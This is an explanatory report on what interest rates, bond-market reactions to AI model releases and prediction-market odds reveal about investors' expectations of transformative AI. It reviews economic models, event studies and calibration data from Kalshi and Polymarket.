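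Many other things affect long-term rates. Ageing populations and longer retirements increase saving, which holds rates down. Greater government borrowing and the investment needed for the shift to low-carbon energy push rates up, and foreign investors may add to this pressure by putting less of their savings into Western bonds as the world economy fragments. The yield on an inflation-protected bond also compensates investors for risk and for the bond being harder to sell than an ordinary government bond.

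Central bankers disagree even about the direction of AI's effect on interest rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, and says he has slightly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to lower costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

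Interest rates remain far below what a confident forecast of explosive growth would imply. In March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates. Two months later, the economist Sumner (2026) also noted the absence of extremely high rates in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*. Two-year yields have risen recently, but this does not show that investors expect explosive growth, because these yields include expected inflation and mostly follow what the Federal Reserve is likely to do next.

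### Would people really save less?

Few people plan their savings around world output in 2050, so the formula may assume more foresight than they have. Chow and colleagues accept that if everyone were short-sighted, a coming boom or extinction would not affect rates. But they argue that even if households are short-sighted, rates would still respond as long as professional investors look ahead and trade on what they foresee.

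The more likely someone thinks extinction is, the less reason she has to save rather than spend now, because she gets nothing from her savings if everyone dies. The formula already accounts for this. That answers another doubt, that someone who thinks extinction is likely might still save as usual because savings matter only if she survives.

Some evidence suggests that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. After a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which often kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. However, someone who expects to die young may still save for her children, and she would lose that reason to save if she expected them to die too. Chow and colleagues found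 essentially no research on how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction itself.

### More of the same, or something new?

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An economy can grow by producing more of what people already buy, or by producing things that nobody could buy before, and the two have different effects on saving. Someone who expects food and clothes to become almost free has less reason to save. But if she expects a treatment that adds 30 healthy years to her life and costs $200,000, she has a new reason to save, even if she will be much richer by then.

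Chow and colleagues discuss a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which new goods keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. In that model, the prospect of an AI boom would leave real rates unchanged. Rates would also stay the same if people cared only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, because growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would not make them feel richer.

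These exceptions apply only to the boom, because they depend on people being alive to buy new goods or envy their neighbours. Expecting extinction would still raise rates. Past growth also brought new products, from antibiotics to smartphones, yet real rates in cross-country data are higher when people expect faster growth. That is a reasonable answer to the new-goods exception for ordinary growth, but new goods might make up a much larger share of growth from AI.

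### A chance of stagnation could hide a chance of a boom

Investors may also think growth might stop. They would then save more, because money would be worth more to them in a future without growth, and the extra saving would lower rates. Low rates could therefore reflect a chance of a boom and a chance of stagnation whose effects cancel out.

In the bond example, a 12% chance of no growth for 30 years would fully offset the effect of a 10% chance of a boom on the interest rate. If the bad outcome were a 1% fall in consumption every year, a 7% chance would be enough. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of a boom therefore needn't conclude from today's rates that investors disagree.

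The effect of a 50% chance of a boom on bond yields is much harder to offset. Even if growth were certain to stop without the boom, the bond would still yield 3.3%, more than it would with steady 2% growth and no chance of a boom. Stagnation would also hurt company profits, so investors who took it seriously should pay less for shares, but American shares were close to record prices for much of 2026.

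### Nervous people save more

In the example so far, everyone gains from the AI boom. Suppose instead that it would halve a worker's consumption because AI does her job for less. A 10% chance of that would make her want to save more, and if people like her set the price of the bond, its yield would fall from 3% to 2.2%. The same forecast of AI progress can therefore raise or lower interest rates, depending on who expects to gain from it.

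In reply, Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so even if only a small elite became extremely rich, its wish to spend sooner would largely determine those prices. They also thought that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits for the whole economy.

The first reply is weaker than it looks. A start-up founder who expects to be rich in ten years may be unable to borrow much against shares that she can't yet sell, so her optimism does little to push up rates. Worried workers can buy bonds whenever they like, which pushes rates down. In one model that Chow and colleagues cite, the rate depends on whoever most wants to save. Andrews and Farboodi also mention research in which AI's gains go to wealthy households that save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe assets.

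Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which these forces dominate. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints his summary. In the model, AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the return on safe lending falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields on bonds of all maturities fall only slightly, even if businesses adopt AI very fast. If this model is right, bond yields can be low even when investors expect AI to transform the economy.

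The bond manager PIMCO expects something similar over the next few years. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI may increase precautionary saving and lower real rates even while it raises long-run growth. PIMCO sells bond funds, so it has an interest in a forecast that is good for bonds, but its reasoning matches Maresca's.

### Traders who cannot wait decades

If short-sighted households keep interest rates too low, professional traders are supposed to push them up. Chow and colleagues estimated that traders could make at least $1 trillion from such an error in American government bonds alone. But a trader who spots the error may not be able to hold her position long enough to profit.

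Suppose an investor borrows a 30-year inflation-protected bond that yields 1.6% and sells it for $62, planning to buy it back more cheaply. If yields rise to 4%, the bond falls to $30 and she makes about $32. But if yields first fall to 0.6%, the bond rises to $84 and she is down $22. If she had set aside only $20 to cover losses, her lender would close the position and she would lose all of it, even if AI later raised yields as she expected.

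A trader who bets that expectations about AI will raise interest rates doesn't have to wait for AI to transform the economy, since she profits as soon as enough other investors change their minds. People can also act on the same belief without taking a trader's risks, for example by owning fewer long-term bonds or borrowing at a fixed rate for a long period. But many of the largest bondholders, such as central banks and insurers, hold bonds for reasons that have little to do with forecasts of AI. And a trader who expects extinction gains only if rates rise while there is still time to spend the money, a problem that affects all bets on catastrophe.

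This objection is most serious for distant events. If a boom were five years away, a trader could expect yields to start rising soon. Low rates are therefore better evidence against a boom by 2031 than against one in 2050.

### A race to own AI wealth

A year before he published the model in which interest rates fall, Maresca published one in which they rise. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will take over human work and that the income from this work will go to whoever controls the AI. The wealthier a household is when the technology arrives, the more AI labour it controls, so households race to build up wealth beforehand.

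In this model, a rush to accumulate wealth raises interest rates, although more saving normally lowers them, because owning productive capital, such as machines and buildings, brings an extra reward. For example, $100 of capital might earn $4 a year from production and also improve its owner's claim on future AI labour by an amount that she values at $8 a year. She will lend the $100 only if the loan pays at least $12 a year, so interest rates can reach 12% while capital earns only 4% from production.

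In Maresca's main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. These rates apply before transformative AI exists, because households care about their position on the day it arrives. Three assumptions matter most:

- Control of AI labour is proportional to wealth, so a household with twice the wealth gets twice the share.
- Households expect transformative AI about when current forecasts of AI timelines say it will come.
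- They understand the race and change their saving because of it.

If governments taxed AI income and shared it out, the wealth people held when transformative AI was invented would matter less, so they would have less reason to race to save beforehand. Real one-year rates are far below 10%, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong about today's investors. They may not expect transformative AI soon, or they may expect it but not believe that their savings will determine how much of it they own.

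The same economist has derived interest rates of up to 16% from one set of assumptions about AI and nearly zero from another. The two models differ in who gains from AI and what people can do to prepare, so neither result is necessarily a mistake. Until researchers know which model is closer to how investors think, they can't tell from the level of interest rates whether investors expect transformative AI.

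### Long timelines or a mistaken market?

Chow and colleagues offered two ways to read low interest rates. Investors may be right that transformative AI is unlikely for 30 to 50 years, in which case people with shorter timelines should reconsider. Or investors may badly underestimate how soon it will come, in which case anyone who knows better can profit by betting that real rates will rise, and philanthropists can borrow cheaply now to fund AI safety. They considered it reasonable to start by assuming that markets are efficient, but advised readers to treat their argument as one model among several.

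Both readings assume the formula is roughly right about how AI would affect rates. The most direct way to check is to ask people who manage large bond portfolios how likely they think it is that, within 30 years, growth will exceed 30% a year or humanity will die out. If most of them put it at about 1%, low rates reflect what they believe, and the dispute is about whether they are right. If they put it at 40% and still accept a real yield of about 2%, the formula is missing something important, such as fear of losing out or having nowhere better to put the money.

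If investors see an AI boom coming, long-term real rates should rise years before growth does. If AI instead raises growth to 5% or 6% a year and long-term real rates jump only afterwards, that would suggest the market had been wrong. Researchers would need to see rates jump to rule out Maresca's 2026 model, in which rates stay low even during a boom. Slow growth and low rates into the 2040s would favour long timelines, though by then people would know this without looking at bond yields.

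## How do bond markets react when a new AI model is released?

Apart from AI, most things that affect long-term interest rates, such as ageing populations, change slowly. So if yields tend to move the same way in the few weeks around each major AI release, AI news is a plausible cause. Researchers can also study that movement without knowing what yields should have been beforehand.

Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around the release of new AI models. This is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't show whether they became more or less hopeful about economic growth, because yields could fall in either case.

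### Thirty release dates

The payments on a Treasury bond (one issued by the American government) are fixed, so a change in its price means investors have changed how much they value future money, how much inflation they expect, or how much they trust the government to pay. Expected inflation has much less effect on the price of inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS).

In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi use 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. These four companies' models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The dates run from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and 16 of them are in 2025.

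After a release, Treasury yields fell on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A ten-basis-point fall raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%.

A simple average can count the same fall in yields more than once when releases come close together. For example, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025, and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a regression that estimates the typical change in yields for each day before and after a release. If a date is five days after one release and ten days before another, the regression treats that day's change in yields as the sum of both effects.

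They then checked whether chance could explain the result:

1. Pick random trading days as fake release dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones.
2. Run the same regression on the fake dates.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and count how often the fake dates produce a change as extreme as the real one.

This permutation test assumes that companies release models at random times within a year. A second test drops that assumption. It shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days and checks whether the release dates line up as well with the shifted yields as with the unshifted ones.

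### Good and bad news about AI

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so an average over all 30 could hide two different reactions. To separate the two kinds of release, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a platform where volunteers predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests, including a long Turing test and a test of robotic skill. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases, which they count as good news about the speed of AI progress, and later around the other 13.

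Only the good-news releases coincided with a clear fall in yields. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if AI releases had no connection with yields, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 trading days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
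|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 with good news | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 with bad news | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

There is fairly strong evidence that yields fall in the three weeks on either side of a release, and weaker evidence that they stay down for six weeks.

A clear result in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when the second group is smaller. A better check is to compare how much yields fell around each release with how much that release shortened Metaculus forecasts. Over the shorter window, yields tended to fall more around the releases that shortened forecasts more. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation between the releases' rankings on these two measures was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. Over the longer window, there was no clear relationship.

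Oddly, yields did not rise around the bad-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "bad" releases and 1.3 points around the good ones. But that probability was almost always above 95% from autumn 2023, so the evidence for this explanation comes almost entirely from a few early releases.

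### How the result changed after 2025

The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), used 15 events from 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. It left out 2025 because of that year's tariffs and other changes in American policy. Average yields fell by more than 12 basis points, and Andrews and Farboodi concluded that new models might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth.

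Andrews told MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he had expected growth expectations to rise, if they moved at all, and found the fall "very, very surprising". Others took the fall as a sign that markets do not expect AI to be transformative. The blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" to the question in the title of Andrews and Farboodi's September 2025 version, whether markets believe in transformative AI, and reprinted the abstract.

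The 2026 version doubles the number of events and still finds that yields fall, which makes a fluke less likely. But its conclusion is closer to "yes", because investors who thought AI would never matter much should not change the price of a 20-year bond when a new model comes out. The researchers now also take seriously several explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth.

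### What the fall would mean in a simple model

In the formula Chow and colleagues used, real interest rates fall when investors expect slower growth or think either extinction or a world of plenty is less likely.

Andrews and Farboodi applied this to forward yields, the rates investors can lock in today for lending that starts in the future. The average release lowered the inflation-adjusted rate for lending that starts in ten years by about 0.098 percentage points, compared with ordinary periods. If extreme outcomes explain the whole drop, their yearly probability fell by 0.098 percentage points. If expected consumption growth explains the whole drop, it fell by 0.098 divided by γ, which measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. With γ at 2, expected yearly consumption growth fell by 0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049 percentage points.

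Greater uncertainty about long-run growth could also lower yields. But a mistake about the growth rate compounds over time, so this uncertainty should lower rates more for lending further in the future. The researchers found no such pattern.

The model needs some strong assumptions:

- People can insure themselves against everything, including losing their jobs to AI, so one average household can stand for the whole country.
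- AI's long-run effect on growth starts after an initial ten years.
- The chance of an extreme outcome has nothing to do with how much AI raises growth. Andrews and Farboodi admit that this is doubtful, since more capable AI would probably bring such an outcome closer.

The model is hard to take literally when its estimates are added up across releases. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. That probability would have had to start at 2.93% or higher, and 2.93% a year amounts to a 45% chance over 20 years. The 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, which is hard to reconcile with such a belief.

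The totals would be easier to believe if investors had raised their estimates again between releases. In its own tally, PIMCO found that yields fell by a total of about one percentage point on AI release days and would have risen by two points over the period without those days.

Part of the fall must have another cause, because long-term Treasuries gained more than TIPS. If only the chance of an extreme outcome had changed, ordinary Treasuries and TIPS that pay out on the same date would have gained equally, since both would be worthless after extinction. The difference suggests that investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

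### Gains that go to people who save

Bond yields can fall on good news about growth if the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose out from AI. This happens in Maresca's 2026 model, which Marginal Revolution reported.

The fall could also come from the winners' own saving. Rich people save a larger part of their income, so if AI makes the owners of capital richer, they will have more money to lend and interest rates may fall. In Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the long-run interest rate is

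ρ ÷ (1 + θW),

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If the owners' wealth then grows by half, the rate falls to 1.6%. Workers' wages also rise in this model, so it is a more cheerful explanation than Maresca's.

However, the savings explanation fits the distant future better than the weeks around a release. An earlier abstract by Caballero emphasised that growing wealth lowers the return that owners require. In the July 2026 revision, interest rates first rise because companies compete for money to invest, and end up lower only once companies have installed a great deal of AI equipment. If so, good news about AI should raise yields on short-term bonds, but Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around good-news releases.

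### A richer government is a safer borrower

Hanno Lustig, a finance professor, argues that good news about AI could make Treasuries safer. He starts from the claim in *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) that investors now price American government debt as a risky asset. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make that debt easier to repay.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, works through the arithmetic using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions. Faster growth raises revenue much more than mandatory spending, which leaves most of the extra revenue for bondholders.

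An extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would, by one estimate, raise the $32.1 trillion market value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. In the 17 model releases studied, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. By the same estimate, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 percentage points per release to cause that fall. This is easier to believe than the large drops in expected growth that the simple model implies.

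The estimate is rough. The post gives two figures for how much tax revenue grows with each 1% of economic growth, 1.07% and 1.53%, and two for the fall in yields, 70 and 101 basis points. More fundamentally, the CBO's forecasts imply that the government will spend more than it raises over the next 30 years, even before interest. The debt's entire market value therefore depends on surpluses after 2055, which the calculation assumes to match today's price. Congress could also give the extra revenue away, as it did with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

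Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation in two ways. If the American government had become a safer borrower, credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against it failing to pay, should have become cheaper, but their price hardly changed around AI releases. Corporate bond yields should also have fallen less than Treasury yields, but the gap between them did not widen around good-news releases. These results are evidence against the explanation but don't rule it out, because AI news might have made companies safer too.

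### Models that anyone can download

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines whether the reaction depends on the type of model. Most models in the original study were closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama. The paper compares 24 closed releases with 23 open ones between late 2022 and 2025, using a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release and a regression that Andrews and Farboodi later adopted.

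| Releases | Change in 30-year Treasury yield | Change in 30-year TIPS yield |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Fell 13 to 18 basis points | Fell 7 to 10 |
| Open | Rose 11 to 15 basis points | Rose 7 to 9 |

When both types were combined, the effect on yields was close to zero. If that is right, new AI models have not steadily pushed rates down, and the large totals from the simple model mostly disappear.

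In several of Björkegren's checks, the rise in yields around open releases was hard to tell apart from their general upward trend. The fall around closed releases and the gap between the two types held up better. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around good-news releases, though less clearly.

Open models also tend to be less capable, and many come from China, but Björkegren found that neither difference explained the gap. He found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's findings. He suggests that opposite reactions to open and closed models may have cancelled each other out.

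The gap may exist because open models spread the gains from AI more widely, while closed models send more of them to a few companies and their shareholders. That would fit the explanations based on wealthy savers. Open models might also lead many more firms to borrow and build their own systems, which would push interest rates up. The public-finance explanation fits the gap less well, because growth from open models should raise tax revenue too.

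### How far can we trust these dates?

**The sample of releases is small.** Dropping any one release hardly changes the results, but dropping certain pairs or trios can make the good-news result statistically insignificant. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023. Bond moves around that date are hard to interpret because Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier, and bank failures usually send investors into Treasuries.

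**Yields start to fall too early**, two to three weeks before a release. Some outsiders see models in advance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But Polymarket's odds on when GPT-5 would come out began to rise only four days ahead, although rumours about its quality had circulated for months. Leaks can explain some of the early fall in yields, but something unrelated to AI could also have caused it.

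The release windows overlap. Each window in the longer analysis covers 61 trading days, and 2025 had 16 release dates, so the average trading day that year fell within nearly four windows, or about two with the shorter window. This leaves few days outside any window for comparison, and the regression can separate the releases only by assuming that each has the same effect and that overlapping effects add together.

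Other news also moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. The fall around good-news releases remained significant for longer-term bonds. It also stood out when they drew their fake release dates from the days of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences. This makes it less likely that the fall occurred because AI companies happened to release models alongside other important events.

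An event study also misses effects that build up slowly. AI companies are borrowing heavily, and *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how this adds to the supply of long-term debt that investors must absorb. In May 2026, 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007, and analysts partly blamed such borrowing, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). MSCI is more sceptical in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), because investors increasingly treat AI companies' bonds as riskier than Treasuries, so the two compete less for the same buyers. Any such pressure on yields would come from months of borrowing and would hardly show up around release dates.

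### Attention, but in which direction?

The choice of releases affects the result more than any of the statistical tests do. The measured fall in yields is clear when the list is mostly closed models, but almost disappears when half the models are open. Still, both studies find that yields fall around releases of closed models, and Christensen and Rudebusch found that the natural rate also fell around major AI releases. Bond investors are therefore probably not ignoring AI altogether.

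We can't tell from yields alone whether those investors expect slower growth, a smaller chance of catastrophe, more inequality or healthier public finances. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that she and Andrews had no direct evidence on investors' beliefs. Researchers could gather some by asking the same bond managers to forecast growth, inflation and government debt shortly before and after each release. Lower growth forecasts after a release would support the simple model, while higher growth forecasts with lower debt forecasts would support Lustig and his colleagues.

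The researchers chose their methods using data that end in 2025, so an easier test would be to repeat the analysis on models released in 2026. If yields again fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, the pattern would be much less likely to be due to chance.

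## How accurate are betting odds on AI questions that settle soon?

A bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month settles within weeks, so we can check whether the odds were right. On the two largest exchanges, prices in the last days before settlement have been good forecasts on average. The main exception is cheap contracts, which usually pay out less often than their prices imply. There seems to be no published accuracy record for AI contracts alone. Many of them have few traders or confusing rules, and some attract people with inside information, so their odds deserve less trust than those on a presidential election.

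### Turning odds into probabilities

A bookmaker sets its own odds and changes them as bets come in. Suppose it offers decimal odds of 5.0 that a company will release a new model this month and 1.15 that it won't. Decimal odds are the total payout per dollar staked, so a winning $10 bet at 5.0 returns $50. A bettor must win one time in five to break even at those odds, so the implied probability of a release is 1 ÷ 5.0 = 20%. The implied probability of no release is 1 ÷ 1.15 = 87%.

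These add up to 107%, and the extra 7% is the bookmaker's margin. If customers stake $20 on a release and $87 against it, the bookmaker collects $107 and pays out about $100 whatever happens. The usual way to remove the margin is to divide each figure by the total:

- Release: 20 ÷ 107 = 18.7%
- No release: 87 ÷ 107 = 81.3%

This assumes the bookmaker takes the same proportion from both sides, but many take more from bets on outsiders. If the whole margin came from the bet on a release, the bookmaker's real estimate would be 13%.

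*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes how customers bet against each other on Kalshi, an exchange. One trader, the maker, offers to buy "Yes" or "No" at a stated price, and another, the taker, accepts. Six days before the American inflation figure for April 2025 came out, a taker could buy "Yes" on inflation above 0.3% for 32 cents or "No" for 72 cents. Buying both cost $1.04 and guaranteed a payout of only $1, so the gap between offers costs takers money much as a bookmaker's margin does. Kalshi displayed a 28% chance, the price of the last trade, but anyone who wanted to buy "Yes" for less than 32 cents had to post an offer and wait.

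Until April 2025, Kalshi also charged takers (traders who accept an existing offer) a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price) per contract. The fee was 6.7% of the stake on a 5-cent contract and 0.35% on a 95-cent one, so buyers of unlikely outcomes paid proportionally far more.

### Does the price equal the average belief?

Manski's objection is that a price may be far from what traders believe on average. If 100 traders each bet their full budget of $1 and the price is 40 cents, those who think the chance is above 40% buy "Yes" and get 2.5 contracts each. The others buy "No" at 60 cents and get 1.67 each. Each "Yes" needs a matching "No", so the market clears when 40 traders buy "Yes" and 60 buy "No". We can therefore infer from the price only that 40% of traders think the chance is above 40%.

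Suppose a contract is priced at 40%, and 40 of 100 traders think the event is more likely than that. If those 40 put it barely above 40% and the other 60 think it is impossible, the average belief is about 16%. If the 40 are certain it will happen and the others put it just below 40%, the average is about 64%. For any price p, if the share of traders with estimates above the price is also p, the average belief can be anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

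Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied with their model in which traders vary their stakes and the price equals the average belief. Bürgi and colleagues point out that this result requires beliefs to be spread symmetrically. They add that later work found no other standard attitude to risk in the same family for which the result holds exactly.

The dispute depends on how people choose the size of their bets. The median trade on Kalshi was $35, a tiny part of most people's wealth, so few traders can be betting everything they own. But someone who deposits $35 for fun and puts it all on one contract behaves like a trader in Manski's model. An average belief as far from the price as Manski's limits allow would also require an odd combination of individual beliefs, so for prices near the middle, the average belief is probably much closer to the price. Someone who only wants a forecast can avoid the problem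 by checking how often contracts at a given price paid out.

### The record on Kalshi and Polymarket

Bürgi and colleagues compared prices with outcomes for 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025. They left out contracts that had less than $1,000 of trading or were open for less than a day, and recorded prices at closing and every 24 hours for up to ten days before. Contracts with higher prices paid out more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached.

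They also found a favourite-longshot bias, a pattern long known from horse racing in which bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) do worse than bets on likely ones (favourites). People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If all of these contracts had cost 5 cents and there were no fees, a 60% loss would mean that only 2% paid out. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The average return across all contracts was about −20%. The cheap contracts can explain almost all of this loss, since a third of the recorded prices were 10 cents or less.

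The researchers reproduced this pattern in a model where traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. There was some evidence that the bias was shrinking over time.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts. Every contract has equal weight in the table.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket | Polymarket, technology only |
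|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to April 2025 | November 2022 to March 2026 | November 2022 to March 2026 |
| Settled contracts | 46,282 | 591,187 | 3,656 |
| Return below 10 cents | Worse than −60% | −6.3% | −20.7% |
| Return on favourites | Small gain above 50 cents | +0.3% from 90 cents | +0.8% from 90 cents |

The Kalshi returns include fees and the Polymarket returns don't, so the two aren't directly comparable. The size of the bias on Polymarket also depends on how the purchases are weighted. If every dollar counts equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 19%, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. If every event counts equally, regardless of how many contracts it has, they gained 4%. The dollar-weighted return is lower because bettors spent most on longshots in the events where longshots did worst.

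A small forecasting error can cause a large loss for bettors. Counting every dollar, the cheap Polymarket contracts must have cost about 1.2 cents on average and paid out about 1% of the time. Someone who buys thousands of them loses a lot of money from that difference, but a reader who takes 1.2 cents to mean "very unlikely" is still about right.

The technology column is the closest available record of how accurate AI odds have been. It also includes contracts unrelated to AI, and technology made up only 1.1% of the money spent on Polymarket. When contracts count equally, technology longshots have lost about as much as those in politics or crypto. A 5-cent price on an AI question probably means a chance slightly below 5%, say 4%, and a 90-cent price probably means a chance close to 90%.

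### How time and trading volume affect accuracy

Prices further from settlement tend to be too close to 50%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measures this with a slope b, fitted so that

actual odds ≈ (odds implied by the price)^b,

ignoring a separate correction for contracts that pay out too often or too rarely at every price. A slope of 1 means prices need no adjustment. On Kalshi the average slope was 0.99 in the final hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. With a slope of 1.32 these become 3.06 to 1, a probability of 75%. For political contracts a week from settlement, the same price meant about 83%. Some of this gap is the cost of tying up money, which matters much more for bets on AGI than for bets that settle in a few weeks.

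The study has no category for AI. It puts Polymarket bets on technology launches under "other", along with celebrity bets, so we can't be very confident that its slopes apply to AI contracts.

More trading generally makes odds more accurate, because traders have reason to correct a wrong price only if they can win enough money by doing so. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi forecast the presidential race better than every model based on polls. But Kalshi's contracts on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were less accurate.

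In Kalshi's political markets, the prices of trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the actual frequencies of outcomes than the prices of single-contract trades, with slopes of 1.74 and 1.19, respectively. A large order therefore doesn't prove that the buyer is well informed. This pattern did not appear consistently on Polymarket, so it may come from Kalshi's rules or customers.

### Release dates and the best model

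Many AI contracts ask whether something will happen by a certain date, such as the release of a model or a company's stock-market listing. Contracts on the same event with different deadlines show when traders expect it. In late August 2026, Orrery's *Anthropic IPO by __?* listed these Polymarket prices for Anthropic's listing:

| Deadline | Price | Implied chance of listing since the previous deadline |
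|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 2 cents | 2% |
| 30 September | 14 cents | 12% |
| 31 October | 72 cents | 58% |
| 31 December | 82 cents | 10% |

Anthropic listed on 19 November, in a period that traders had given a 10% chance. That was a poor forecast, but outcomes with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The contracts were also thinly traded, with only $798 of volume on the 30 September deadline.

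Even a contract's deadline needs careful reading, because exchanges can define the same event differently. Armani (2026) explains in *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* that Kalshi's listing contracts settle when the company confirms the offering, for example by setting the share price, while Polymarket's settle when trading opens. These events are usually one or two business days apart, so if a deadline falls between them, the two exchanges can correctly settle in opposite ways. The gap can be longer for model releases, since a company may give a model to selected customers weeks before the public can use it.

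Contracts on which company has the best AI model usually settle according to Arena's rankings. A buyer is therefore betting on which model Arena's visitors prefer, which may not be the one that performs best at programming or research. Arena can also adjust its scores for the length and formatting of answers, and the leader can depend on whether the contract uses the adjusted ranking.

Judging the accuracy of these monthly contracts on their own would take years. Suppose the favourite costs 80 cents every month for two years and wins 17 times out of 24, or 71% of the time. A perfectly calibrated market would do that badly or worse about 19% of the time, so this record would be only weak evidence of overconfidence.

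### What was Anthropic's listing worth?

In early November 2026, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* put the chance of a valuation of $1.50–1.75 trillion at about 66%. That figure is the midpoint between the prices for buying "Yes" (68.3 cents) and selling it (62.7 cents). Buying "Yes" on all eight possible outcomes would have cost $1.14 for a guaranteed payout of $1, and the extra 14 cents is twice the bookmaker's margin in the first example.

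The winning bracket depends on the share count as well as the share price. The table applies the three share counts used earlier to the $83 offer price and the $97.17 first-day close, and lists the early-November odds for each bracket.

| Shares counted | At $83 | At $97.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued shares (13.20 billion) | $1.10 trillion: below $1.25 trillion (1.5%) | $1.28 trillion: $1.25–1.50 trillion (6.5%) |
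| Plus staff options and awards (16.04 billion) | $1.33 trillion: $1.25–1.50 trillion (6.5%) | $1.56 trillion: $1.50–1.75 trillion (65.5%) |
| Fully diluted (18.09 billion) | $1.50 trillion: $1.50–1.75 trillion (65.5%) | $1.76 trillion: $1.75–2.00 trillion (18%) |

Four different brackets could win Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's value, even though the share prices are undisputed. At the offer price, the fully diluted value is only about $1.5 billion above $1.5 trillion, so 0.1% fewer shares would have put it in the bracket below. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) gives this fully diluted figure as the company's value, so a bettor who saw it might have assumed that the favourite had won. We have not confirmed which bracket Polymarket paid, so we count the contract as neither a hit nor a miss.

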